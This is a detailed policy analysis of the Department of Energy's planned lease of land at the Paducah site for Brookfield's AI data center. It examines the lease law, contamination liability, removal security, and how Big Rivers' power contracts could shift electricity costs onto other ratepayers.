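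The department has considered giving up some of the site. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Paducah Site Completes Key Survey, Advancing Toward First Land Transfer* (2025) described a 188-acre parcel as "slated for transfer to the community". Nine months later, the department's *Lease of Real Property (Leasing Parcel C)* (2026) described a plan to lease a parcel of the same size, almost certainly the same land. This may not be a change of plan, because the department's rules use "transfer" for both sales and leases.

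Perkins Coie explained that two laws let the department lease land at Paducah. Section 161g of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gives it a general power to acquire, sell and lease property, and sets no maximum lease length or minimum rent. The Hall Amendment of 1993 is narrower. It covers only government-acquired land at a department site that is closing or changing its function, and the department must control the land and not need it when it signs the lease.

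The department's May 2026 form for the 785 acres cites the Hall Amendment, not section 161g. Its *Lease of Real Property (Leasing Parcel A)* (2025), which covers General Matter's parcel, does the same. The Hall Amendment's limits therefore probably apply to Brookfield.

In both forms, the department also cited its rules for transferring land at former nuclear weapons sites to promote economic development. The law behind those rules requires it to notify the congressional defense committees and wait 30 days before transferring the land. Members of Congress may therefore learn of the final deal before the public does.

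### Length, renewal and rent

The Hall Amendment limits a lease to 10 years, but the energy secretary may include an option to renew it for longer after finding that this would promote national security or be in the public interest.

A ten-year lease would be too short for this project. If signed in January 2027, it would expire in January 2037, about five years after NextEra expects to finish the gas plants. It would also not cover the department's timetable, which has up to three and a half years of development and construction, followed by at least ten years of data center operation.

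The renewal clause may therefore matter more to Brookfield than the rent. With a firm option, Brookfield could extend the lease as long as it had met its obligations, and banks could lend against buildings that will last for decades. At Idaho, the department offered only to consider renewals after a formal review, so a bank would have to allow for a possible refusal. Those weaker terms would benefit taxpayers by letting the department raise the rent or change other conditions after 10 years, but Brookfield would probably want a discount or invest less.

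The Hall Amendment also lets the department charge less than the market rent and accept payment in kind. The tenant's work to protect and maintain the property can count as some or all of the rent. Under its slightly stricter economic development rules, the department generally tries to get market value, but it can accept less if the land needs considerable new infrastructure or if a discount would serve the purposes of the laws on shrinking the weapons complex. Brookfield could make a good case that the land needs such infrastructure, because the campus would need far more power than the existing lines can carry.

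The department can keep rent from the lease only as far as Congress allows in advance in a spending law, and the rest would go to the Treasury. It can use the rent it keeps to administer the lease, maintain the leased property or clean up the Paducah site, and must report to Congress each year on what it kept and spent. Payment in kind, such as a tenant repairing a road at Paducah, avoids the limit on keeping rent because it benefits the site directly, but it is harder for outsiders to value.

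### Which land Brookfield would get

Brookfield will probably get all of the land on offer. The Department of Energy had "tentatively identified" about 785 acres when it opened the bidding, according to the Exchange Monitor, a trade publication that covers nuclear cleanup. The department gave the figure as up to 700 acres in slides published by the National Academies, but it wrote in its August 2026 account that the development would sit on approximately 785 acres.

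The 600 acres that Kentucky Living reported may be the part the data center itself would occupy. The department has not used that figure. If it is right, about 185 acres would be left for roads, drainage, a buffer around the buildings, or power equipment.

NextEra would struggle to fit everything it plans into that space. The 2 GW of gas plants might take up 100 acres, and the 2.6 GW of batteries could need another 150 or more. In July, the Department of Energy said only that the power plants would be "at or near" the campus.

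Whether NextEra Energy needs a lease depends on where it builds its plants. On the 785 acres, it would need either its own lease or a sublease from Brookfield. NextEra and its partners mentioned a lease only for Brookfield in their July release, but the Department of Energy allowed for "one or more" leases when it opened the bidding. If NextEra built on private land nearby, it would need no federal lease, and the department's rules on removal and foreign ownership would not cover the plants.

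The 188-acre parcel is another possible location, though nobody has publicly linked it to NextEra. Together with General Matter's land and the 785 acres, it would bring the total that the department has leased or plans to lease to about 1,070 acres, or 30% of the site.

At its December 2025 industry day, the Department of Energy presented the project as a way to reindustrialize the former Kentucky Ordnance Works, according to summaries of its *Commercial AI & Energy Generation Infrastructure Program Request for Offer*. The factory made TNT from December 1942 to August 1945, and its production areas lay west of the later enrichment plant. The data center tract is also west of the plant, so it probably includes at least part of the old works. TNT factories of that period often left explosive residues in the soil, so Brookfield may have to deal with waste unrelated to uranium.

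### What the department told bidders

The department offered the land "as is, where is", according to Perkins Coie. In an ordinary property contract, this means the owner makes no promises about the land's condition. If Brookfield's builders hit unstable ground, an old foundation or an unmapped pipe, Brookfield would normally bear the cost and the delay. The phrase does not by itself make a tenant responsible for cleaning up the government's old pollution.

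Perkins Coie also quoted the department's statement of the lease's purpose, under which the tenant would build, own and run the data center and its power supply. Brookfield, rather than the government, would therefore probably own the buildings, and that would help McCracken County tax them at close to their full value.

The department refused to fund the project and told bidders that it would charge for any services it provided at the site. It has much to sell, including access to a sewage treatment plant and a permit to take 30 million gallons of water a day from the Ohio River, but it did not publish prices. If it charged less than the full cost, taxpayers would subsidize the campus in a way that would not show up in the rent. A fair price could help taxpayers, because the site's water and sewage systems have few other users to share the fixed costs.

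The department requires a tenant to get its written consent before transferring rights to a company under foreign influence, which could complicate Brookfield's borrowing. A bank that finances buildings on leased land usually takes the lease as security so that it can sell the project if the borrower stops paying. Many of the investors rich enough to buy a campus of this size are foreign pension funds or sovereign wealth funds, and the department could block a sale to any of them. The bank might charge more interest or lend less because there would be fewer potential buyers. The department could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance which kinds of buyer it would accept.

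The lease also needs to define what counts as a transfer. Brookfield might keep the lease in the same company but sell half of that company's shares to a foreign fund. It could do this without the department's consent unless the consent rule also covered changes in the tenant's ownership.

### General Matter's lease

General Matter's lease is the best available model for Brookfield's, because the department signed it under the same law and at the same site. Its rent and length are not public. The department omitted both from its announcement, and the copy of the lease it listed among the papers for the EPA and Kentucky was redacted. But the June 2025 file describes many of the other terms the department planned.

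| Term | General Matter, about 100 acres | Brookfield, about 785 acres |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed; announced August 2025 | Unsigned in late August 2026 |
| Rent and length | Not public | Not public |
| Other benefit to the department | Tenant receives at least 7,600 cylinders of leftover uranium | None announced |
| Permitted use | Industry, as the county's zoning code defines it | AI data center and power supply |
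| Groundwater | No supply wells | Not public |
| Old contamination | Department keeps its cleanup duties | Department keeps its cleanup duties; other terms not public |
| End of lease | Tenant removes surface structures and restores the land | Tenant dismantles the project; details not public |

If the department applied General Matter's groundwater terms to Brookfield, they would address some of the residents' concerns. General Matter may not install supply wells or do anything that would materially alter the flow of groundwater beyond what its planned construction requires, and it must certify its compliance each year. But it may pump out water during shallow excavation and construction. That exception could allow far more pumping on Brookfield's 785 acres than on General Matter's 100, so the department would have reason to tighten it.

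The limit to industrial use would protect the neighbors less. It would keep houses off the land but would not keep the campus quiet, because the county's zoning code, as of June 2025, defined industry partly by the noise, odor, glare or vibration that people could notice beyond the property.

General Matter's lease was also more attractive to the government because the company will take at least 7,600 cylinders of uranium hexafluoride. The department says this saves taxpayers about $800 million in disposal costs, or roughly $105,000 a cylinder. That estimate may be too high, because enriching the material again removes only a small part of it and leaves most of the uranium as waste, so the saving depends on who has to dispose of it. Still, the department could accept a low rent from General Matter and come out ahead. Brookfield would take none of the department's waste, so the case for charging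 it a low rent is weaker.

General Matter also has a ten-year, $900 million enrichment contract with the department, according to West Kentucky Star's *General Matter gets big DOE contract, ramps up for construction in Paducah*. The department could therefore put pressure on the company through both the contract and the lease. But the department has announced no plan to buy anything from Brookfield.

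The largest difference is that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires the owner of an enrichment plant to show that money will be available to dismantle it, while no federal regulator requires this of a data center's owner. If the department wants the same protection from Brookfield, it has to write that requirement into the lease.

### What the rent could be worth

Even a full market rent might be small compared with the investment, because it would be rent for bare land. If the 785 acres were worth $50,000 an acre, or about $39 million in total, a 7% annual rent would be about $2.7 million. In the busiest data center markets, land with a good power supply has sold for more than $1 million an acre. At $1 million an acre, a 7% rent would be about $55 million a year.

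If all of the cleanup's projected $17 billion cost were still to be spent, and were spread evenly until 2065, it would be about $440 million a year. The lower rent would cover less than 1% of that, and the higher rent about 13%.

Brookfield could argue for the lower price, since most of the power supply that would make the land valuable does not exist yet and the companies would pay to build it. The department could reply that the campus would also use power lines, waterworks and roads that taxpayers built. A rent that started low and rose once the computers were running would reflect both arguments. The department could also ask for a small share of the campus's income, which would protect taxpayers if the rent proved too low.

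Payment in kind might be worth more than cash. The chips and related equipment could cost $63 billion, so the use of one-thousandth of them would give the department access to $63 million worth of equipment. But Brookfield could find this hard to arrange if its customers owned the chips.

A discount on the rent would raise the taxable value of Brookfield's right to use the land, so the county and schools would recover in taxes only a small fraction of the rent that the federal government gave up.

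### Who would pay for old contamination

In General Matter's case, the department planned to confirm in the lease that it would keep its existing cleanup duties. It also had the company study the land's condition, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Site Characterization and Environmental Monitoring (Parcel A)* (2025). Such a study gives both sides a baseline for judging whether the tenant caused any solvent later found in the soil.

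A baseline would be more important on Brookfield's western tract than on General Matter's parcel. The department knew of no significant spill or waste disposal on General Matter's parcel, which had never needed a Superfund cleanup. Brookfield's tract is much larger and probably includes land from the TNT works. With fewer samples per acre, the department and Brookfield would have more room to argue about who caused any contamination.

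The lease also has to cover cases where construction makes old pollution more expensive to deal with. For example, Brookfield might dig a foundation and bring up contaminated soil that the department would have left in place. The department caused the contamination but would have had no disposal bill without the digging. If the lease made the department pay, taxpayers would be covering part of Brookfield's construction costs. If it made Brookfield pay, the company would have a reason to test the ground carefully and avoid building on contaminated parts of the tract.

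Under the law on transferring former weapons sites, the department can also agree to protect a tenant and its lenders against claims for injury or property damage from the department's own pollution. The protection does not apply to the extent that the tenant contributed to the release. Brookfield's lenders are likely to ask for this protection, which could cost the department a lot if neighbors sued. It might not cover waste from the TNT works, because the department did not cause that pollution. Brookfield might have to seek separate protection from the Army or accept the risk.

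Cleanup crews and the data center could also interfere with each other. In General Matter's case, the department kept the right to enter the land for cleanup as long as it did not materially disrupt the company's work. The same wording could cause more trouble at a data center that runs day and night. Brookfield could object to dust near its cooling equipment or to a power cut that crews needed for safety. The department might then have to choose a slower method or pay compensation. It could avoid much of this by listing the cleanup work it already expects to do and having Brookfield agree to that work before signing.

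### Default, half-built buildings and removal

A large investment manager usually leases land through a separate company that owns little besides the project. If the Paducah project failed, the department might have no claim on Brookfield's other assets. To protect itself, the department would need a guarantee from a larger Brookfield company, or a bond or bank letter of credit that it could draw on if the tenant stopped paying.

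Removal could cost far more than the rent. Perhaps $25 billion of the announced investment would go into buildings, cooling and electrical equipment, excluding chips and power plants. If removing all this cost 1% of that, the bill would be $250 million, or more than 90 years of rent at $2.7 million a year. Selling copper, transformers and generators would recover some of the money, but a bankrupt tenant's lenders would probably take the most valuable equipment first. A strong guarantee could therefore be worth more to taxpayers than a higher rent.

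A failure during construction would be the hardest to deal with. The department might get back land covered with foundations and empty shells, with no tenant to finish them. If demand for computing remained strong, a new developer might take over, and the half-built campus could be worth more than the bare land, but if the project had failed because demand had collapsed, few companies would want it. The department could require Brookfield to post security for each building before starting work on it, so that the total grew with the cost of removing the buildings.

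Lenders can help here, because they would rather finish a project than lose their money. They will probably ask for time to correct a default before the department ends the lease, and for the right to bring in a new operator. The department would benefit from agreeing if it set a time limit, because otherwise the site could stand idle for years while the lenders looked for a buyer.

The department may also want its own right to end the lease, for example if the cleanup or national security required it. Brookfield would expect compensation, and by then it might have spent tens of billions of dollars on the campus. Unless the lease capped compensation, taxpayers could face a very large claim.

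When its lease ends, General Matter must remove the structures on the surface, return the soil and ground cover to their earlier condition, and sow plants that flower throughout the season to feed pollinators. But the department described the removal duty only for surface structures. If it used the same wording in Brookfield's lease, it could be left with a data center's deep foundations, buried cables and large pipes.

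The department can also approve another use for General Matter's land instead of having everything removed. For a data center, that choice will depend on how well the buildings have aged. The shell and the grid connection could be useful for decades, while cooling and electrical systems designed for today's chips may become outdated much sooner. Brookfield would save money if the department let it leave the buildings standing. The department should therefore agree only after checking that someone else wants them, and should keep its security until a new tenant has taken on the cost of removing them.

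## Who would pay for the electricity

The partners in the Paducah American Energy Hub promise that the campus will cover its own costs, and they say in their FAQ that it will not affect local electricity rates. NextEra's chief executive, John Ketchum, promised "not a dollar of added cost" on any existing customer's bill. The department expects bills to fall, because the project would send surplus power to the regional grid. According to Niemeyer, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said on television on the day of the announcement that data centers in general reduce electricity prices.

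Skeptics doubt that a utility can take on a customer this large without putting its other customers at financial risk. If the campus used less power than planned, closed early or went bankrupt, someone would still have to pay for what the utility had built or bought to serve it. Tate (2026) reported in *With more data centers on the horizon, communities worry about rising electricity* that residents have repeatedly brought up the cost of electricity at crowded meetings in Kentucky, Tennessee and West Virginia.

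The University of Kentucky Center for Applied Energy Research (2026) concluded that a data center's effect on electricity bills depends on whether the right rules are in place before it is built. At Paducah, most of those rules would be in the power contract, which nobody has published.

Ketchum's version of the partners' promise covers every existing customer, but the FAQ mentions only homes and small businesses. That leaves out the factories and mills that also buy power from Big Rivers.

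### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

The partners and the department both cite the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed at the White House on March 4, 2026. According to the American Public Power Association, the companies promised, among other things, to build, bring or buy enough new generation to meet their own needs and to pay for the grid upgrades they require.

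On July 23, six days before the Paducah announcement, President Trump extended the pledge to governors, state legislators, developers and power suppliers, according to the EPA (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that 23 governors and at least 187 companies, including NextEra, had signed. Big Rivers has signed too, Tate reported. It is unclear whether Brookfield has signed, though its chief executive said the project would follow the pledge.

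Nobody can enforce the pledge as it stands, so a household whose bill rose could not sue Brookfield for breaking it. Fortune called it nonbinding, and Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* (2026) describes it as an industry commitment that the administration chose over new legal requirements. Inside Climate News concluded that utilities and regulators would have to put the promises into effect. The department could also do so at Paducah by writing them into the lease.

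The White House's *President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026) cites results from other states as evidence that the pledge works, including at least $1.4 billion for customers in Indiana over 15 years and savings of more than $100 a year for a typical household in Georgia. Many of the figures are projections, and not all of the deals resulted from the pledge. Louisiana's regulators, for example, approved the power plants for Meta's data center in August 2025, more than six months before anyone signed it. The examples are better evidence that a well-written contract can make a data center contribute to other customers' costs.

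The Paducah schedule does not fit the pledge well at first, because power bought from existing plants before the gas plants open would not be new supply. NextEra Energy wrote in July that it would add generation in stages as the campus grew, but the only equipment it has scheduled before 2032 is batteries.

Kentucky also requires developers to submit an energy plan to the state showing how they will protect residential customers, under an executive order Governor Beshear issued on August 6. He had said in June that he would not let a data center come into the state and "pass along the cost of energy", LINK nky (2026) reported. The Paducah partners do not appear to have published such a plan.

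### From NextEra's plants to Brookfield's meter

NextEra's plants would feed the grid rather than the campus alone, so their electricity would mix with power from other plants. Contracts and meters would determine what each customer paid for.

Brookfield would pay its retail electricity bill to Jackson Purchase, which would keep a charge for its own services and pass most of the money to Big Rivers. Big Rivers would also keep a charge and pay for the electricity, which could come from NextEra or from the regional market run by the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO). MISO manages the grid across much of the central United States.

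The partners have not explained how NextEra would sell its power, which matters a great deal to other customers. Big Rivers could sign a long contract to buy everything the gas plants produce and resell it to the campus, but it would then owe NextEra money for decades, even if Brookfield left. Alternatively, NextEra could sell into the MISO market and Big Rivers could buy power there for the campus month by month, while NextEra and Brookfield settled the difference between themselves. Big Rivers would then owe little if the campus closed.

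The first arrangement would be a very large risk for a cooperative of this size. If the gas plants cost about $8 billion and the fixed payments came to 10% of that each year, Big Rivers would owe $800 million a year, or about $6,600 for each of its roughly 121,000 customers. If Brookfield left, Big Rivers could resell the power, and it might recover most of the money or even make a profit if electricity were scarce. But that would depend on electricity prices many years from now, and its customers would bear the risk.

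Before the gas plants open, Big Rivers will probably have to buy power from the market. A contract can require Brookfield to pay for that power, but the added demand could still raise the market price for other utilities. Higher prices might hurt or help Big Rivers' own customers, because the cooperative both buys and sells power on the market.

### Why the commission has to approve the contract

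The Paducah site lies outside any utility's certified territory, as the Department of Energy told bidders. A certified territory determines who may sell electricity in an area, but the Kentucky Public Service Commission's power over prices does not depend on it. The commission regulates the rates and service of utilities, including both cooperatives, and utilities must file special contracts with it wherever the customer is.

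The partners brought the project under review by the state utility commission when they chose Big Rivers and Jackson Purchase as suppliers. If Brookfield had planned to generate its own power on federal land, the commission might have had no contract to examine. Federal regulators oversee wholesale power sales, so the commission would not set the price at which NextEra sold power to Big Rivers, but it could ask whether Big Rivers was wise to agree to that price.

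The site's location may also help the cooperatives in negotiations. A Kentucky utility must serve customers inside its certified territory, but Jackson Purchase probably has no such duty at the Paducah site. It could therefore refuse terms that put its members at financial risk, though Brookfield could also look for another supplier.

As of early December 2026, the cooperatives do not appear to have filed a Paducah contract with the Kentucky Public Service Commission. The commission's review time varies. In February it issued a short letter, *Filing No. TFS2026-00037* (2026), accepting an agreement under which the same two cooperatives supply Block Mining, a bitcoin mining company. It took a little over four months to approve a much larger contract for TeraWulf's data center in Hancock County, after two rounds of written questions and a public hearing. At that pace, a Paducah contract filed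 in January 2027 would win approval in May.

The Kentucky attorney general's office can question such contracts on behalf of customers, as it did in the TeraWulf case. At Paducah, it would be examining a project that Attorney General Russell Coleman helped announce.

### Would there be surplus power?

The campus could draw 1,800 MW and TeraWulf's data center another 482 MW. Together they would use more than twice the 1,114 MW that Big Rivers has for all its present customers, so nearly all of their power would have to come from new plants or purchases.

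Of NextEra's "4.6 GW", only the 2 GW of gas would generate electricity. According to the Paducah American Energy Hub's project page, the capacity figures and the $100 billion investment are estimates over the first 20 years and may change.

The spare 0.2 GW would disappear if a large gas unit failed. NextEra has not announced how many units it would build, but suppose there were four of 0.5 GW each:

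| Situation at full campus draw | Gas output | Surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| All four units running | 2.0 GW | 0.2 GW surplus |
| One unit out | 1.5 GW | 0.3 GW shortfall |
| Two units out | 1.0 GW | 0.8 GW shortfall |

Four-hour batteries, holding 10.4 gigawatt-hours when full, could cover a 0.3 GW shortfall for nearly 35 hours, and two-hour batteries could cover it for about 17. Either would be enough for a brief fault, but a week-long repair would leave a gap of about 50 gigawatt-hours, almost five times what the four-hour batteries could hold. Once the batteries ran out, Big Rivers would have to buy power or Brookfield would have to cut its use by about a sixth.

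Planned maintenance also reduces the surplus. A gas plant available 90% of the time can produce 90% of its maximum output over a year. Two gigawatts of such plants would therefore average 1.8 GW, which is what the campus would use at full load. There would then be no surplus over the year, although power would flow out of the campus in some hours and into it in others.

The campus will probably use less than its maximum most of the time. If it averaged 1.5 GW, the plants could send an average of 0.3 GW to other customers, provided NextEra found it profitable to run them. Demand in the MISO region peaks at around 120 GW, so this would be about 0.25% of the peak. The extra power might lower prices slightly, but customers in Paducah would share the benefit with tens of millions of people.

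The batteries are a better argument for the project than the spare gas capacity. Utilities must show that they have enough capacity to meet demand when supply is tightest, and batteries that can run for about four hours can count toward that requirement. Discharging 2.6 GW of batteries on the hottest afternoons could also reduce prices when they are highest. But the capacity payments would go to whoever owned the rights to that capacity, so without a clause giving Big Rivers' members a share, NextEra or Brookfield could keep all the money.

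### Power lines

The site's existing 161-kilovolt connection is too small for the full campus. The gas plants and batteries would need their own connections, and probably some new lines to the campus. The Paducah American Energy Hub's fact sheet lists 600 acres for the data center and 500 for the power equipment, more than the department's 785 acres.

In the MISO region, the owner of a new power plant pays for most of the grid upgrades needed to connect it. NextEra would presumably recover that money through the price of its power. The lines needed to serve a large customer are a greater risk to other ratepayers, because a utility can add their cost to the transmission costs that all its customers share. The power contract can prevent this by requiring the large customer to pay for the lines directly.

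A local contract has less effect on who pays for the biggest regional transmission lines, because MISO spreads the cost of some of them across many utilities, including those whose customers gain little. In the TeraWulf case, a lawyer from an environmental group warned that ratepayers could have to pay regional transmission costs caused by the data center (Niemeyer, 2026, *State utility regulator approves contract for hyperscale data center in Hancock County*). That concern carries more weight at Paducah, where the campus would be nearly four times as large.

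A large customer can also make existing transmission lines cheaper for everyone else by paying part of the lines' fixed cost. TeraWulf expects to pay more than $10 million a year for transmission. At the same rate per megawatt, Brookfield would pay about $37 million a year.

### The TeraWulf contract

The commission approved TeraWulf's contract on August 21, 2026, less than a month after the Paducah announcement. It covers a 482 MW data center at the former aluminum smelter in Hancock County, where the AI company Anthropic has agreed to lease the computing space for 20 years. Big Rivers supplies the power through Kenergy, another of its three member cooperatives. Niemeyer reported that the commission found the contract had "adequate protections" for ratepayers and set fair rates.

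Big Rivers would buy all of the data center's power from the MISO market and pass on the full cost. It would use none of its own plants. Big Rivers Electric Corporation's *Justified DataPower LLC/TeraWulf Inc. Retail Electric Service Agreement* (2026) contains several other protections:

- The contract lasts 15 years, and for the first six TeraWulf must pay as if it were using the full 482 MW.
- TeraWulf must provide collateral worth twice its highest expected monthly bill. It must also prepay or guarantee the cost of the capacity that Big Rivers commits to buy for it each year.
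- If unpaid bills grow larger than the monthly collateral, Big Rivers can bill TeraWulf every day and cut off its power if it does not pay by the next business day.
- TeraWulf must deposit the estimated cost of any new lines or equipment, then make up the difference if they cost more.
- In a severe regional shortage, Big Rivers can cut the data center's power before that of homes and ordinary businesses.

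TeraWulf also pays a charge on top of the cost of its power. In a plan it submitted under Beshear's order, TeraWulf (2026) estimated that the charge would start at more than $15 million a year for Big Rivers and more than $1 million for Kenergy. Once Big Rivers has earned a margin equal to 30% of its interest costs, it uses 60% of any further margin to pay down past costs that customers still owe and returns the other 40% as bill credits, which TeraWulf does not receive.

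This is the most believable way for the Paducah campus to lower bills. If Brookfield paid the same extra charge per megawatt, Big Rivers would receive about $56 million a year. If all of that went through the same formula, customers would get back about $22 million in credits, an average of $185 each. Households would get less than the average because large customers use more power. Brookfield might also negotiate a lower rate because it would buy so much more power.

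Outsiders may find it hard to check the price. Big Rivers blacked out the amounts of the extra charges in its public filing and asked the commission to keep them secret indefinitely, arguing that competitors could use them. The public learned the approximate amounts only because they appeared in later documents. In 2025, two other Kentucky utilities, LG&E and KU, instead proposed a standard rate for all new data centers of at least 100 MW, WKMS (2025) reported. The public can examine a standard rate more easily than a contract negotiated with one customer.

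### The steel mill and the smelters

Big Rivers has also signed a contract that moved costs from a large customer to everyone else. The steelmaker Nucor opened a mill in Meade County in late 2022 and employs more than 400 people there. To attract the mill, Big Rivers exempted it from the fuel adjustment clause, the part of a bill that rises and falls with the price of coal and gas. Other customers cover the mill's share, which Big Rivers' chief executive, Don Gulley, estimated at about $11 million a year, according to Forward Kentucky's *Kentuckians paid millions in electricity costs for a steel mill*.

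That is about $91 a year for each customer, or up to $27,500 for each job at the mill. The arrangement runs through 2031 and would cost other customers roughly $100 million by then.

Gulley and the heads of the three local cooperatives, including Jackson Purchase, told the commission that the mill's economic benefits were well worth the higher fuel charges. Big Rivers said the terms were needed to win the project and had strengthened its finances. Gulley warned that an order to refund customers could force Big Rivers to seek an emergency rate increase.

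The commission approved the Nucor contract in 2020 and began to question the fuel exemption only years later, so it could also approve a Paducah contract without noticing every cost. Byron Gary, a lawyer with the Kentucky Resources Council, warned that such costs could again be missed when utilities negotiate one-off deals with data centers. The commission held a hearing on the steel mill's fuel costs on June 4, 2025, and was still adding the recording to the case file in January 2026, according to the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *Notice of Filing* (2026). It is unclear whether the commission has ruled since.

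The steel mill is an imperfect guide to Paducah because Nucor received an open discount in return for several hundred jobs, while Brookfield's partners have promised that the campus will get no subsidy. Arnold (2026) quotes Gulley as saying that protecting existing members is his first principle for data centers, and the TeraWulf contract is much stricter than Nucor's.

Big Rivers' customers have also paid when large users left. The cooperative raised rates after two aluminum smelters stopped buying its power more than a decade ago, and some of the past costs it is still paying down date from that loss. The Hancock County smelter that TeraWulf is replacing was one of the two.

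### Clauses that would protect other customers

Kentucky Electric Cooperatives (2026), the association of the state's cooperatives, says a data center should pay for the costs and risks it creates. The TeraWulf contract is a good starting point, but if Big Rivers also signed a long contract with NextEra, it could not copy the TeraWulf terms unchanged.

Brookfield's minimum payments should last as long as Big Rivers' own commitment to NextEra. A six-year requirement to pay for a fixed amount of power from 2028 would end in 2034, only two years after the gas plants were due to open. The amount should also rise with each stage of the campus, so that Big Rivers never orders power for computers that Brookfield has not promised to install.

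Collateral worth two monthly bills is enough when a utility can stop buying power soon after a customer stops paying, but it would cover less than 1% of the payments due under a 20-year contract. Big Rivers would need much more security, such as a guarantee from a larger Brookfield company or from a tenant with a strong credit rating.

An exit fee would apply if Brookfield left early. The fee could equal the payments Big Rivers still owed, minus what Big Rivers could earn by reselling the power, and would shrink as the plants aged. It should also apply if the federal lease ended, which could happen after the first 10 years.

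Brookfield should pay for new lines before Big Rivers builds them, and for any later upgrades that the campus makes necessary. Another customer that used the same lines could repay part of the cost.

Fuel may be the most expensive item to get wrong. Gas is priced per million BTU, and efficient gas plants supplying the campus at full draw for a year would burn about 100 million of those units. Each $1 increase in the unit price would therefore add about $100 million a year. Big Rivers should keep this fuel entirely out of the adjustment clause that its other customers pay, because even a tenth of that increase, about $10 million a year, would cost them nearly as much as the steel mill does.

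The contract also has to cover the hours when NextEra's plants are not running. Brookfield should either pay the market price for replacement power or cut its use. Power during a winter storm can cost many times the usual price, and a 0.3 GW shortfall at $1,000 per megawatt-hour would cost $7.2 million a day.
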